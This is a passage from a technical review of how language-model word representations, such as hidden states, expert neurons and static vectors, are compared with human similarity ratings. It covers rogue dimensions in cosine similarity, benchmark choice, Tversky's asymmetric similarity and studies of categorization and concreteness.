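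For every combination of feature, model, layer and method, the researchers trained a probe. They used ridge regression, which predicts the feature from a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and keeps the weights small. They fitted each probe on part of a random sample of 4,000 words, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had 50 estimates to average. A probe with thousands of inputs can also find patterns that have nothing to do with the feature. As a control, they shuffled the feature's values among the words, fitted the probe again and subtracted the result. They call the difference selectivity:

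$$R^2_{\text{sel}} = R^2_{\text{obs}} - R^2_{\text{rand}}$$

where R² is the share of variance that the probe explains in words it has not seen.

Context helped with all 58 features. Compared with isolated words, it raised selectivity by a median of 0.112 and plain R² by 0.106. Averaging over 50 sentences worked slightly better than the template, but Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest the template for large studies because it takes much less computation.

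In a left-to-right model, the template gives no information about "cat" in particular, because the words before the blank are the same for every target and the model processes the target before it reads the question mark. If the template still helps, then part of the problem with isolated words must be that they stand at the start of the text, or that the model has no sign of what kind of text it is reading.

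No combination of feature and model had its highest selectivity in the final layer. In the left-to-right models, the best layer was in the last fifth of the network in only 0.86% of cases, and selectivity there was on average 0.07 lower than in the best layer. Averaged and template vectors kept 80 to 90% of their peak selectivity through large parts of the network. Selectivity for isolated words peaked more sharply and in later layers.

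One layer can beat another on selectivity without predicting the feature any better. Selectivity subtracts the score of a shuffled probe, and the shuffled probes always did worse than guessing the average, with R² between −0.58 and −0.01. The subtraction therefore raises every result, and raises it most where the shuffled probe overfits most. This affects the result for models that read in both directions, where the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by plain R². In left-to-right models such as Pythia, the last layers are a poor choice by both measures.

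Different features also peak at different depths. To locate a feature, the researchers averaged the layers' positions, giving more weight to layers where selectivity was further above its lowest value:

$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \lambda(\ell)\,\Delta R^2_{\text{sel},\ell}}{\sum_\ell \Delta R^2_{\text{sel},\ell}}$$

Here λ(ℓ) is the layer's position on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\Delta R^2_{\text{sel},\ell}$ is how far its selectivity exceeds that of the worst layer. Word frequency came in earlier layers, and pleasantness and concreteness came in later ones. With averaged vectors, the order of the features correlated at more than 0.30 between any two models. People probably draw on several of these features when they rate how related two words are, so it isn't obvious in advance which layer to compare with their ratings.

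The embedding baseline thus used isolated words and the final layer, the less favorable choice in both cases. We can't infer from the study how much this lowered the MEN score, because predicting a word's concreteness is a different task from ranking pairs by similarity. A loss of 0.07 in the last layers also seems too small to explain why final-layer vectors match human judgments so poorly. However, the loss could be larger under cosine, which uses the coordinates as they are, than under a probe, which learns how much weight to give each one.

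### How one coordinate can dominate cosine

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in the language models BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer, where even randomly chosen words had vectors pointing in nearly the same direction on average. This uneven spread is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone and suggested that this might be an inherent result of putting words in context.

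A high average cosine doesn't by itself weaken the comparison with people, because the Spearman correlation would stay the same if every cosine rose by the same amount. The correlation falls when whatever raises the cosines also varies from word to word.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that this happens, and that only a few coordinates are responsible. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so it is easy to calculate how much coordinate i contributes for vectors u and v:

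$$CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the coordinate that contributed most and checked how well cosines computed from the remaining coordinates predicted the original cosines.

| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | Variance in cosines still explained without it |
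|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% |
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 98.7% |

Each layer of the four transformers has 768 coordinates, but a single coordinate supplied over 99% of the expected cosine in layer 11 of XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, the largest coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. GPT-2 has three, and its other coordinates explained only 23% of the variance in its cosines. The static vectors have no comparable problem, which is one reason plain cosine works well for word2vec.

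Suppose, for example, that a model has three coordinates, of which the first two record meaning and the third is a rogue dimension. The vectors (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) have nothing in common in the first two coordinates. Their dot product is 100 and both have a length of √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. The vectors (1, 0, 10) and (1, 0, 2) have the same meaning coordinates. Their dot product is 21 and their lengths are √101 and √5, so their cosine is 0.93. The pair with different meanings therefore has a higher cosine than the pair with the same meaning.

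The usual remedy is to standardize the vectors. For each coordinate, the researcher subtracts the average over a large sample of words and divides by the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every coordinate then has an average of 0 and the same spread. If we treat the three vectors in the example as the whole sample, they become (0.71, −0.71, 0.71), (−1.41, 1.41, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, −1.41). The cosine drops to −0.58 for the different-meaning pair and is 0 for the same-meaning pair, so the same-meaning pair now has the higher cosine. Its cosine is still below 1 because its vectors differ in the third coordinate, which now counts no more than the others.

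### What rogue dimensions do in the model

A coordinate with such large values might be large because the model relies on it, in which case it ought to dominate a measure of similarity too. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers. They measured how much this changed the probabilities that the model gives to each token t, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical:

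$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, P') = \sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{P'(t)}$$

P is the original set of probabilities and P′ is the set after the change. The result was averaged over 10,000 predictions for each model.

In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, called rogue dimensions, hardly changed the predictions. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than an ordinary coordinate did, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest. This mismatch was smaller in BERT. A similarity score that consists almost entirely of one coordinate therefore describes very little of what the model does.

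The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in the first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens in other positions. This is a problem for single-word baselines, because if a model receives only the word "cat" with no marker before it, "cat" is in the first position, where cosine is least informative. Words that are split into several pieces also occupy later positions, so the cosine between two isolated words could partly reflect how many pieces they have. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened with Pythia, but if it did, it would help explain why a correlation of 0.25 is so much lower than the scores of older models with context.

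Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether correcting for rogue dimensions brings a model closer to human ratings. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and compared the cosines between these averages with human ratings for 4,577 word pairs from four sets, including SimLex-999 and WordSim-353 but not MEN. Standardizing improved the agreement in nearly every layer of all four models, except in the early layers of BERT. With raw cosine, the last layers had shown little agreement. After standardizing, the later layers matched the human ratings at least as well as the middle layers did.

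They also tried three other corrections. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue dimensions there also vary a lot. Removing the seven directions with the most variance worked in many layers, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing the coordinates with their ranks helped everywhere, though often less than standardizing did.

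This seems to conflict with Tikhomirova and Wulff's finding that late layers are worse. The models and tasks differ, but the sizes of the two results are also compatible. Probes, which can give a rogue dimension a small weight, showed a modest loss in the last layers, while raw cosine showed a collapse. It is likely that the last layers lose a little accessible information about word meaning and that cosine greatly exaggerates the loss.

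### Newer models and alternatives to cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel studied models from 2018 and 2019. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models, including Mistral-7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The tests used pairs of sentences rather than words.

The answer depended on what share of the total variance was in the highest-variance coordinate. This share was below 1% in ten of the models, almost all of them embedding models trained to give similar texts similar vectors. For these ten, no alternative beat cosine by more than a trivial amount on average. The other nine were nearly all ordinary language models, including Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B. For these, cosine's correlation with the correct answers averaged only 0.32, and the best alternative for each test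 added 0.055.

The measures that improved on cosine prevent a single large coordinate from dominating. Comparing only the rank order of the coordinates in the two vectors added 0.053. Canberra distance, which divides each difference by the size of the two values, added 0.051. Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences, added 0.028. Euclidean distance, which squares the differences and so gives large ones more weight, did slightly worse than cosine. Across the 19 models, the gain from switching measures tended to be larger when the largest coordinate held a greater share of the variance (rank correlation 0.86).

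Parupudi also removed the ten directions with the most variance and measured similarity with cosine again. In the nine affected models, the average correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the other measures' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%, so the improvement doesn't come from having fewer dimensions. In the other ten models, the top directions contained useful information, so removing them made cosine slightly worse. Researchers should therefore check the variance of the coordinates before correcting them.

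The problem persists in models from 2023 and 2024, but a gain of 0.05 to 0.10 is small compared with a gap of 0.54. The effect could be larger for isolated words in the first position, which Parupudi did not test, or smaller, because MEN is an easier task.

Expert neurons avoid the problem. Average precision depends only on how a neuron's activations rank the sentences, so multiplying them all by 1,000 would not change the neuron's score. Every neuron is scored from 0 to 1, which has much the same effect as standardizing. This may be why Fedzechkina and colleagues got nearly the same result when they replaced set overlap with the cosine between two concepts' lists of scores. Cosine works well enough on numbers that share a scale, but the raw hidden states in the baseline were not standardized.

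### Labels and units

The search for expert neurons also uses labels, while the baseline has no way to learn which differences between words matter. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, give an idea of how much labels can add. They collected Wikipedia sentences for each word in a benchmark, took BERT's hidden states for the word, averaged over the last four layers, and trained a classifier to tell from the vector which word it was. To compare two words, they gave the classifier the average vector of one and recorded how probable it considered the other:

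$$\text{sim}(w_i, w_j) = p(w_i \mid e_j)$$

where $e_j$ is the vector for word j. If the classifier often takes "burgundy" for "red", the two are similar. Unlike cosine, the measure can differ by direction, so "cat" can be closer to "animal" than "animal" is to "cat".

| Human ratings | Cosine | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MEN | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

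Both columns use the same hidden states, so the gains of 0.05 to 0.13 come entirely from the readout. We can't attribute them to labels alone, because the classifier also learns a weight for every coordinate and could have reduced the influence of rogue dimensions. Comparing the classifier with standardized cosine would separate the effect of labels from the effect of reweighting.

The cosine score of 0.59 on MEN shows that hidden states can score far above 0.25. It comes from plain cosine on late layers of BERT, which is older and much smaller than the largest Pythia model. The main advantage over the Pythia baseline is that BERT was given each word in sentences. But BERT also uses the text on both sides of a word, so we can't credit the whole difference to context.

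The remaining difference is in the units themselves, which the title *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* emphasizes. The contrast between neurons and hidden states is less sharp than it sounds. Fedzechkina and colleagues searched four kinds of unit: the queries, keys and values in the attention layers; the output of those layers; the wide middle part of the MLPs; and the MLPs' output. The model adds both outputs directly to the hidden state, coordinate by coordinate, so those two kinds of "neuron" are contributions to individual coordinates of the hidden state, and only the other two kinds belong to a different set of units.

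None of these studies isolates the effect of the choice of units. The best evidence that hidden states don't need to be broken down into neurons comes from the reverse dictionary study by Xu and colleagues, in which LLaMA 3's hidden states correlated at 0.78 with the ratings in SimLex-999. That is a harder benchmark than MEN, although the model was larger and had definitions to work from. Most of the 0.54 probably comes from the readout, with context contributing the most. Neurons may still have a real advantage, but the published comparison can't show how large it is.

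### The missing baseline

Fedzechkina and colleagues (2025) concluded that expert neurons match people significantly better than "word embeddings". Static word vectors are the best-known kind of word embedding, and they score much higher than 0.25 on MEN. *Comparative Probing of Lexical Semantics Theories for Cognitive Plausibility and Technological Usefulness* (Branco, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) tested several published sets of these vectors on all 3,000 MEN pairs.

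| Vectors | Correlation with MEN |
|---|---|
| fastText | 0.81 |
| word2vec | 0.70 |
| word2vec trained on grammatically linked words | 0.68 |
| GloVe | 0.62 |
| BERT, last four layers | 0.51 |

The fastText vectors did slightly better than the best expert neurons. Branco and colleagues don't report how many of the pairs these vectors covered, although they do for other vectors. Leaving out rare words could raise a score a little, but this is unlikely to matter much here because the vectors were trained on about 600 billion words of text and most words in MEN are common. The comparison is also inexact because expert neurons were tested on only 1,000 of the pairs. Still, Baroni and colleagues reported 0.80 for word2vec on 1,000 MEN pairs in 2014, which supports the fastText result.

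The claim that neurons beat word embeddings therefore holds for one kind of embedding, the final hidden state of an isolated word, but not for good static vectors, which do about as well as the neurons. To predict how people rate pairs of words, a psychologist gains nothing on this benchmark by searching Pythia for expert neurons instead of using a fastText file, which is much easier.

Scores in the table also vary considerably among word embeddings. The static vectors range from 0.62 to 0.81, even though the GloVe vectors came from more text than the fastText ones. BERT's score of 0.51 is 0.08 below what Zhou and colleagues got from a nearly identical BERT model on the same benchmark. Zhou and colleagues averaged the last four layers, while Branco and colleagues concatenated them, and the two teams probably also differed in how they prepared the words. A study that compares a new method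 with only one embedding baseline can therefore find a large or small advantage depending on the baseline.

The score of 0.79 is still evidence about Pythia, but the static baseline makes it less impressive. A program can reach that score by learning only which words occur near each other, without any deeper grasp of concepts.

The figure of 0.84 for agreement between humans also calls for caution, because it is not an upper limit. Zhou and colleagues explain that two annotators rated all 3,000 pairs, and 0.84 is the correlation between their average rating and the crowd's scores. Branco and colleagues made vectors from a word association task in which more than 83,000 people named words that came to mind. Those vectors reached 0.87 on the 89% of MEN pairs they covered. Fedzechkina and colleagues write in the 2026 version that expert neurons match the agreement between humans, but the standard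 for that comparison is the average of two people's ratings.

### Sentences that share words

The high score could also come from similarities between the sentences used to find the experts. The method finds experts for "cat" and "dog" from sentences that Mistral wrote about each, and both groups of sentences probably mention fur, owners and pets. A neuron that responds to the word "fur" could then separate both the cat sentences and the dog sentences from most others. It would count as an expert for both, even if it represented neither animal. The overlap between expert sets would then measure how similar Mistral's sentences are, and Pythia would only have to recognize the words in them.

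The prompts make this more likely. Each one included a word's WordNet definition and asked Mistral for sentences about the word in that sense. The definition of "poppy" mentions "annual or biennial or perennial herbs", and one of Mistral's sentences describes poppies as herbaceous plants that can grow "annually, biennially, or perennially". WordNet tends to define related words in similar terms, so phrases from the definitions could appear in the sentences for many flowers. Mistral was told not to name specific types of the concept, so most sentences about animals should not mention dogs, but it could still use the same vocabulary for two flowers or two pets.

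This would amount to applying the distributional hypothesis to a small collection of text, with Mistral's sentences as the contexts. The comparison sentences partly guard against this, since a neuron that responds to a very common word would fire for them too. But they wouldn't rule out a neuron for "fur" or "perennial", which are the kind of words that related concepts share.

Shared vocabulary alone is not enough to make expert overlap match human ratings. Fedzechkina and colleagues ran the same sentences through Pythia after a single step of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, and found no significant correlation between expert overlap and the ratings. The sentences shared just as many words then as at later checkpoints, so the model has to learn something before the overlap matches the ratings.

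The model might need to learn only something quite simple, though. A trained model has neurons that respond reliably to particular words, and an untrained one has few. Shared words could produce the overlap as soon as such neurons exist. This would also fit the early rise in the correlation, which was already significant at step 512, long before the experts had stabilized.

The result at the first checkpoint may also be a floor effect. In the hierarchy tests at that checkpoint, the percentage of shared experts was zero for all ten categories in the smallest model and for nine of ten in the other two. If most pairs of words share no experts, their overlap is zero whatever the sentences contain, and there is nothing to correlate with human ratings. The cosine between full lists of average precision scores doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would be a better measure at this checkpoint. The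 embedding baseline, which uses no sentences, also had no significant correlation there. Nearly any measure of an untrained model should give a null result, so this one is little evidence about the sentences in particular.

### A fair test

An experiment could separate these explanations by starting from the published baseline and changing one thing at a time. All versions would use the same Pythia model, sentences and 1,000 test pairs. The other 2,000 pairs in MEN would be used to choose the layer and the threshold for experts, so that no method is tuned on the test pairs.

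| Version | What the change from the row above tests |
|---|---|
| Isolated word, last layer, raw cosine | Starting point, about 0.25 |
| Average over the word's 400 sentences, last layer, raw cosine | Context |
| The same, with the layer chosen on the other 2,000 pairs | Layer |
| The same, with standardized hidden states | Scale of the coordinates |
| Average precision score for each coordinate of that layer | Labeled comparison with other sentences |
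| The same scores for the coordinates of all layers | Combining layers |
| The same scores for the units in attention layers and MLPs | Neurons instead of hidden states |

The standardized version should use averages and standard deviations computed from the sentences for all the words together. The order of the changes matters because standardizing may help less once a better layer has been chosen, so some of the combinations are worth running separately. Researchers must also choose where in the sentence to read the activations. The hidden state at the word itself is the natural choice for an embedding, but an expert neuron may have scored highly because it responded to a different word in the sentence. Researchers should therefore run both methods twice, once with the activations at the word and once with those from the whole sentence. If expert overlap falls sharply when only the word's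 own position counts, much of the agreement came from the other words in the sentences.

Two baselines need no language model. One is fastText, reported with the number of pairs it covers. The other uses only the words in Mistral's sentences. For each concept, a researcher would count how often each word other than the concept's name appears in its 400 sentences, convert the counts to PMI as in the older count models, and compute the cosine between concepts. This measures how well the sentences alone predict human ratings. If the word counts also reach about 0.79, the published score would be weak evidence about how Pythia organizes concepts. If they score much lower, the confound is less serious. In either case, the researcher could check whether expert overlap still predicts the ratings among pairs whose sentences have the same number of words in common.

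A second set of sentences, written by people, would show whether the result depends on Mistral's style and the WordNet definitions. The rest of the experiment would take little computing time. Fedzechkina and colleagues needed about 136 seconds per concept to find the experts in the largest model and 8 seconds in the smallest, and a researcher can save the hidden states during the same run.

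## Do similarity ratings measure human concepts?

Even a fair comparison of readouts on MEN would show only how well each one predicts people's ratings of relatedness. People know much more about concepts, such as that tea, unlike a cup, can replace coffee at breakfast, that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin, and how it feels to throw a ball. Other kinds of human data capture this knowledge, and representations rank differently depending on the data. FastText and expert neurons score about the same on MEN, but LLaMA 3's hidden states do far better than fastText on SimLex-999, and word2vec beats most language models at predicting which birds people consider typical.

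### Related or similar?

Hill and colleagues object that older benchmarks mix up similarity and relatedness. Coffee and tea are similar because both are hot drinks made from plants, while coffee and cups are closely related but have almost nothing in common. WordSim-353 gives "coffee" and "cup" 6.8 out of 10, a higher score than "car" and "train", which share a function, materials and wheels. A model therefore loses points for correctly treating coffee and cups as different kinds of thing.

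Similarity and association often go together. Hill and colleagues took word pairs from a large free association study and measured how close the words in each pair are in WordNet, which arranges concepts by kind. Strength of association correlated with this closeness at 0.65. But more than 10% of the pairs were far apart in WordNet despite being associated, such as "refrigerator" and "food" or "lung" and "disease".

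SimLex-999 contains 900 pairs from the association study and 99 pairs of unassociated words. The set has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs, ranging from very concrete to very abstract. The instructions taught similarity by example rather than definition, using synonyms ("cup" and "mug"), near-synonyms ("alligator" and "crocodile"), and words that are related but not similar ("car" and "tyre"). Each of 500 American participants rated 119 pairs from 0 to 6, with the pairs shown in small groups. Each group after the first began with the last pair of the previous group, to keep participants' use of the scale consistent. Participants also answered check questions, such as choosing the most similar pair from "bread" and "butter", "bread" and "toast", and "stale" and "bread". The researchers excluded 99 participants who failed a check or disagreed too much with the rest, which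 left at least 36 ratings for every pair.

For the MEN dataset, raters compared each word pair with 50 other pairs, each time choosing the pair whose words were more related. A pair's score is the number of times raters chose it.

Hill and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by having 100 new people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex instructions. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.73 for pairs that other researchers had classed as similar or unrelated, and at only 0.38 for a subset that included the pairs classed as associated but not similar. People can evidently judge the same words in at least two ways, so there is no single set of human similarities for a model to match.

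The choice of task also affects which model scores best. When Hill and colleagues trained several models on the same 150 million words of news, the older method Latent Semantic Analysis did best on MEN, while word2vec did clearly best on SimLex-999. All the models did worse on SimLex-999 than on MEN, and worse still on the 333 most strongly associated pairs in SimLex-999. Words like "coffee" and "cup" often occur together, so a model that learns from co-occurrence tends to overrate their similarity.

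A high MEN score is therefore weak evidence about similarity in this stricter sense. Expert neurons could easily have the same weakness as word2vec, since sentences about coffee and sentences about cups probably share words such as "kitchen" and "steam". The resulting overlap would raise scores on MEN and lower them on SimLex-999. Fedzechkina and colleagues could test this by running their search on the SimLex-999 words.

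Neither benchmark is right for every purpose. Hill and colleagues suggest that similarity matters more for building a thesaurus or translating, and association for sorting texts by topic.

### Tversky's objection to distances

The psychologist Amos Tversky raised a deeper problem in *Features of Similarity* (1977), which is that people's judgments of similarity often depend on the direction of the comparison, while a distance is the same in both directions. Most people would rather say that North Korea is like China than that China is like North Korea, and they also give the first comparison a higher similarity rating. The better-known or more typical item usually serves as the point of reference.

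Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, so the direct route from A to C can't be longer than the route through B. In Tversky's counterexample, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba is similar to the Soviet Union because of their politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union are not similar at all. People seem to change the basis of comparison from one pair to the next.

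Tversky proposed to compare sets of features instead of points in a space. If A and B are the features of two things a and b, the similarity of a to b is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

where f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term counts what the two have in common, the second what only a has, and the third what only b has. When people ask how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α is larger than β. Most people know more about China than about North Korea. Comparing China to North Korea therefore puts the larger weight on a long list of features that North Korea lacks, and the similarity comes out lower.

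Cosine can't reproduce this, because multiplying v by w gives the same result as multiplying w by v. The angles between vectors, though not their cosines, must also satisfy the triangle inequality. If "asteroid" and "belt" have a cosine of 0.9, and so do "belt" and "buckle", each angle is about 26 degrees. "Asteroid" and "buckle" can then be at most 52 degrees apart, so their cosine must be at least 0.62. If the first two cosines are only 0.7, the third can be as low as −0.02, so the constraint hardly matters for moderately close pairs.

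One reply keeps the text statistics and replaces the distance with a conditional probability. Suppose "mountain" occurs 100 times in a text and "top" 1,000 times, and they occur together 50 times. The probability of finding "top" near "mountain" is 50/100, or 0.5, but the probability of finding "mountain" near "top" is only 0.05. In 2007, Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum developed this idea with a topic model, which treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. The association from word 1 to word 2 is

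$$P(w_2 \mid w_1) = \sum_z P(w_2 \mid z)\,P(z \mid w_1)$$

where z runs over the topics. "Asteroid" suggests a topic about space, in which "belt" is fairly probable. "Belt" also suggests a topic about clothes, in which "buckle" is probable. But "asteroid" doesn't suggest clothes, so its association with "buckle" can be close to zero.

In 2017, Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths compared a topic model with word2vec and GloVe, using human word associations. They found that the geometry of word2vec and GloVe kept them from capturing some patterns in the human data, while the topic model, trained on a fairly small, curated collection of text, reproduced the asymmetries in people's associations, at least qualitatively.

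This is an argument against cosine more than against vectors. Word2vec learns separate vectors for a word and for its neighbors. Together they give the probability of "top" appearing near "mountain" and of "mountain" appearing near "top", which can differ. This asymmetry disappears when researchers discard the neighbor vectors and take cosines. The classifier that Zhou and colleagues trained on BERT's hidden states also gives a different score in each direction. Researchers can also let the comparison depend on context, for instance by projecting countries onto a line for politics in one case and a line for geography in another. Jamaica, Cuba and the Soviet Union can then all be points in one space, with Cuba close to Jamaica in geography and close to the Soviet Union in politics.

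Expert neurons fit Tversky's approach surprisingly well, because each concept is already a set. Tversky also described a version of the measure as a ratio:

$$S(a,b) = \frac{f(A \cap B)}{f(A \cap B) + \alpha f(A - B) + \beta f(B - A)}$$

If f counts the members of a set and α and β are both 1, the formula gives Jaccard similarity, which Fedzechkina and colleagues used. Suppose again that "cat" has 300 experts, "dog" has 200, and they share 100. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.25 in both directions. With α at 1 and β at 0, the similarity of "cat" to "dog" is 100/300, or 0.33, and the similarity of "dog" to "cat" is 100/200, or 0.5. Researchers could therefore calculate an asymmetric measure from the same neurons, without searching for new ones.

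MEN and SimLex-999 can't show whether this would be an improvement, because both give each word pair a single rating regardless of order. A symmetric measure therefore doesn't score lower on them for ignoring direction. Free association norms do record direction, but they measure which word comes to mind, not how similar two things are.

### Categories and typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used data they digitized from three classic 1970s studies of how people sort things into categories, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Participants had rated how good an example of its category each item is. For example, an orange is a typical fruit and a squash is not, and a dress is more typical clothing than a Band-Aid.

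The researchers tested more than 40 models, including word2vec, GloVe, BERT and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each item's input embedding in every language model and its hidden states at every layer in the sentence "This is a [word]." They divided the items into as many groups as there were human categories, using k-means, an algorithm that puts items with nearby vectors together.

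Adjusted mutual information measures how well the models' groups match the human categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. Input embeddings averaged about 0.45, and the best hidden layer about 0.55. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2vec and GloVe did about as well as the best layers of recent models. All the models had learned, at least roughly, which things go together.

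The gain from input embeddings to hidden states is less certain than these averages suggest. The researchers chose the best layer for each model by its score on the same human categories, which favors the hidden states. The input embeddings' average of 0.45 is also hard to reconcile with a table in the paper's appendix, where no input-embedding score for any model and dataset is above 0.29. But the table also appears to contain errors, because it includes negative values for normalized mutual information, a related measure that can't be negative.

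The second test was of typicality. Shani and colleagues computed the cosine between the vector for each item, such as "robin", and the vector for its category name, such as "bird", then correlated these cosines with people's typicality ratings. The table shows the results for some of the models on the two larger datasets. The "best layer" is the one that did best in the clustering test.

| Model | Input embeddings, 1975 data | Input embeddings, 1978 data | Best layer, 1975 data | Best layer, 1978 data |
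|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.35 | 0.44 | – | – |
| GloVe | 0.33 | 0.35 | – | – |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Word2vec did best on both datasets, but its match with people was modest. GloVe came second, ahead of CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. The researchers describe a trade-off in which the layers that separate categories best are worse at ranking the members within them. CLIP, BERT and the larger Llama model fit this pattern, but the smaller Llama model ranked members as well or better at the layer that best separated categories.

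Shani and colleagues conclude that language models lack the graded structure of human categories. How they measured typicality could explain much of this result. Raw cosine is unreliable in many hidden layers, and they took typicality scores from the layer that was best for a different task. Llama also splits items into 2.2 tokens on average, so an item's input embedding is often an average over word fragments. They found no link between tokenization and their results, but they did not report typicality scores with standardized vectors.

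The third test, which gives the paper its subtitle, measures how efficiently a system of categories compresses information. For a set of items X divided into groups C, the score is

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \times \text{distortion}$$

and a lower score is better. The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. Eight items in two groups of four give 1 bit, because knowing the group rules out half of the items. Eight items in four groups of two give 2 bits. The second term is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the center of its group. Having a few large groups keeps the first term low, and having many tight groups keeps the second low. β sets the balance and was 1 in the main analysis.

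K-means clusters of the models' vectors always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that models compress information aggressively, while people keep categories that are less efficient and richer in meaning.

The comparison is biased toward this result because k-means is designed to minimize the average squared distance to the center of each group, which is what the distortion term measures. The human categories come from people who never saw the model's vectors, and there are no human vectors in which to measure their distortion. For a given number of groups, these categories can hardly do better than groups fitted to the model's vectors. Nearly any set of vectors would give the same result. Static vectors do too, and input embeddings had even lower scores than hidden states. Across 13 chat models, the score also had no significant correlation (−0.20)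 with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The findings about training are more reliable. Across 57 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, agreement with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first fifth of training. It then improved slowly, while the layer that agreed best moved from the 29th to the 23rd. Pythia's expert neurons similarly matched human ratings long before the individual neurons had stabilized.

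### What models share with people

A correlation with human judgments doesn't show what produces the agreement. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, tested whether concreteness produces it, meaning the difference between words like "table" and "justice". They chose 40 German nouns that were close in meaning overall but varied in concreteness. Forty people divided up the 9,880 possible sets of three nouns, and each person picked the odd one out in 247 sets. Any two nouns appeared together in 38 sets, and their similarity was the share of those sets in which people picked the third noun.

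| Vectors | Correlation with human similarities |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 |
| fastText | 0.51 |
| BERT large, input embeddings | 0.37 |
| BERT base, input embeddings | 0.24 |
| GPT-2, input embeddings | 0.14 |

Static vectors did best again, but the researchers took only the input embeddings of BERT and GPT-2, averaged over the pieces of each word. These embeddings don't use context, so the table contains no evidence about hidden states.

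To measure the role of concreteness, Iaia and colleagues used several hundred other words to fit a regression that predicts a word's vector from its concreteness. They subtracted the predicted vector from the actual one for each of the 40 nouns and repeated the comparison with people. Agreement fell by 20.6% on average, and by 26% for word2vec, which would take it from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word length, frequency or similarity of spelling in the same way never lowered agreement by more than 7.6%.

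The paper's title describes the agreement as "driven by" concreteness, which is too strong if about four fifths of the agreement remains after concreteness is removed. The procedure removes only the part of the vectors that has a straight-line relation to concreteness, so concreteness may explain more of the agreement than this suggests. But the researchers chose nouns that varied in concreteness and kept other properties within narrow limits, which gave concreteness more influence than it would have in an ordinary list of words. They also removed three other aspects of meaning: how easy a word is to picture, how pleasant it is and how exciting it is. None lowered the agreement as much as concreteness did. Differences they didn't test, such as whether a word refers to a person, could explain the rest.

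Concreteness is only one part of what people know about concrete things. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some scales covered general properties, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Six covered the senses, and five covered actions with different parts of the body. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini received the same instructions as the human participants.

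For each scale, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, they found no evidence that the model agreed less well. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the action scales. GPT-4 did best, with no detectable shortfall on seven of seven general scales, four of six sensory scales and two of five action scales.

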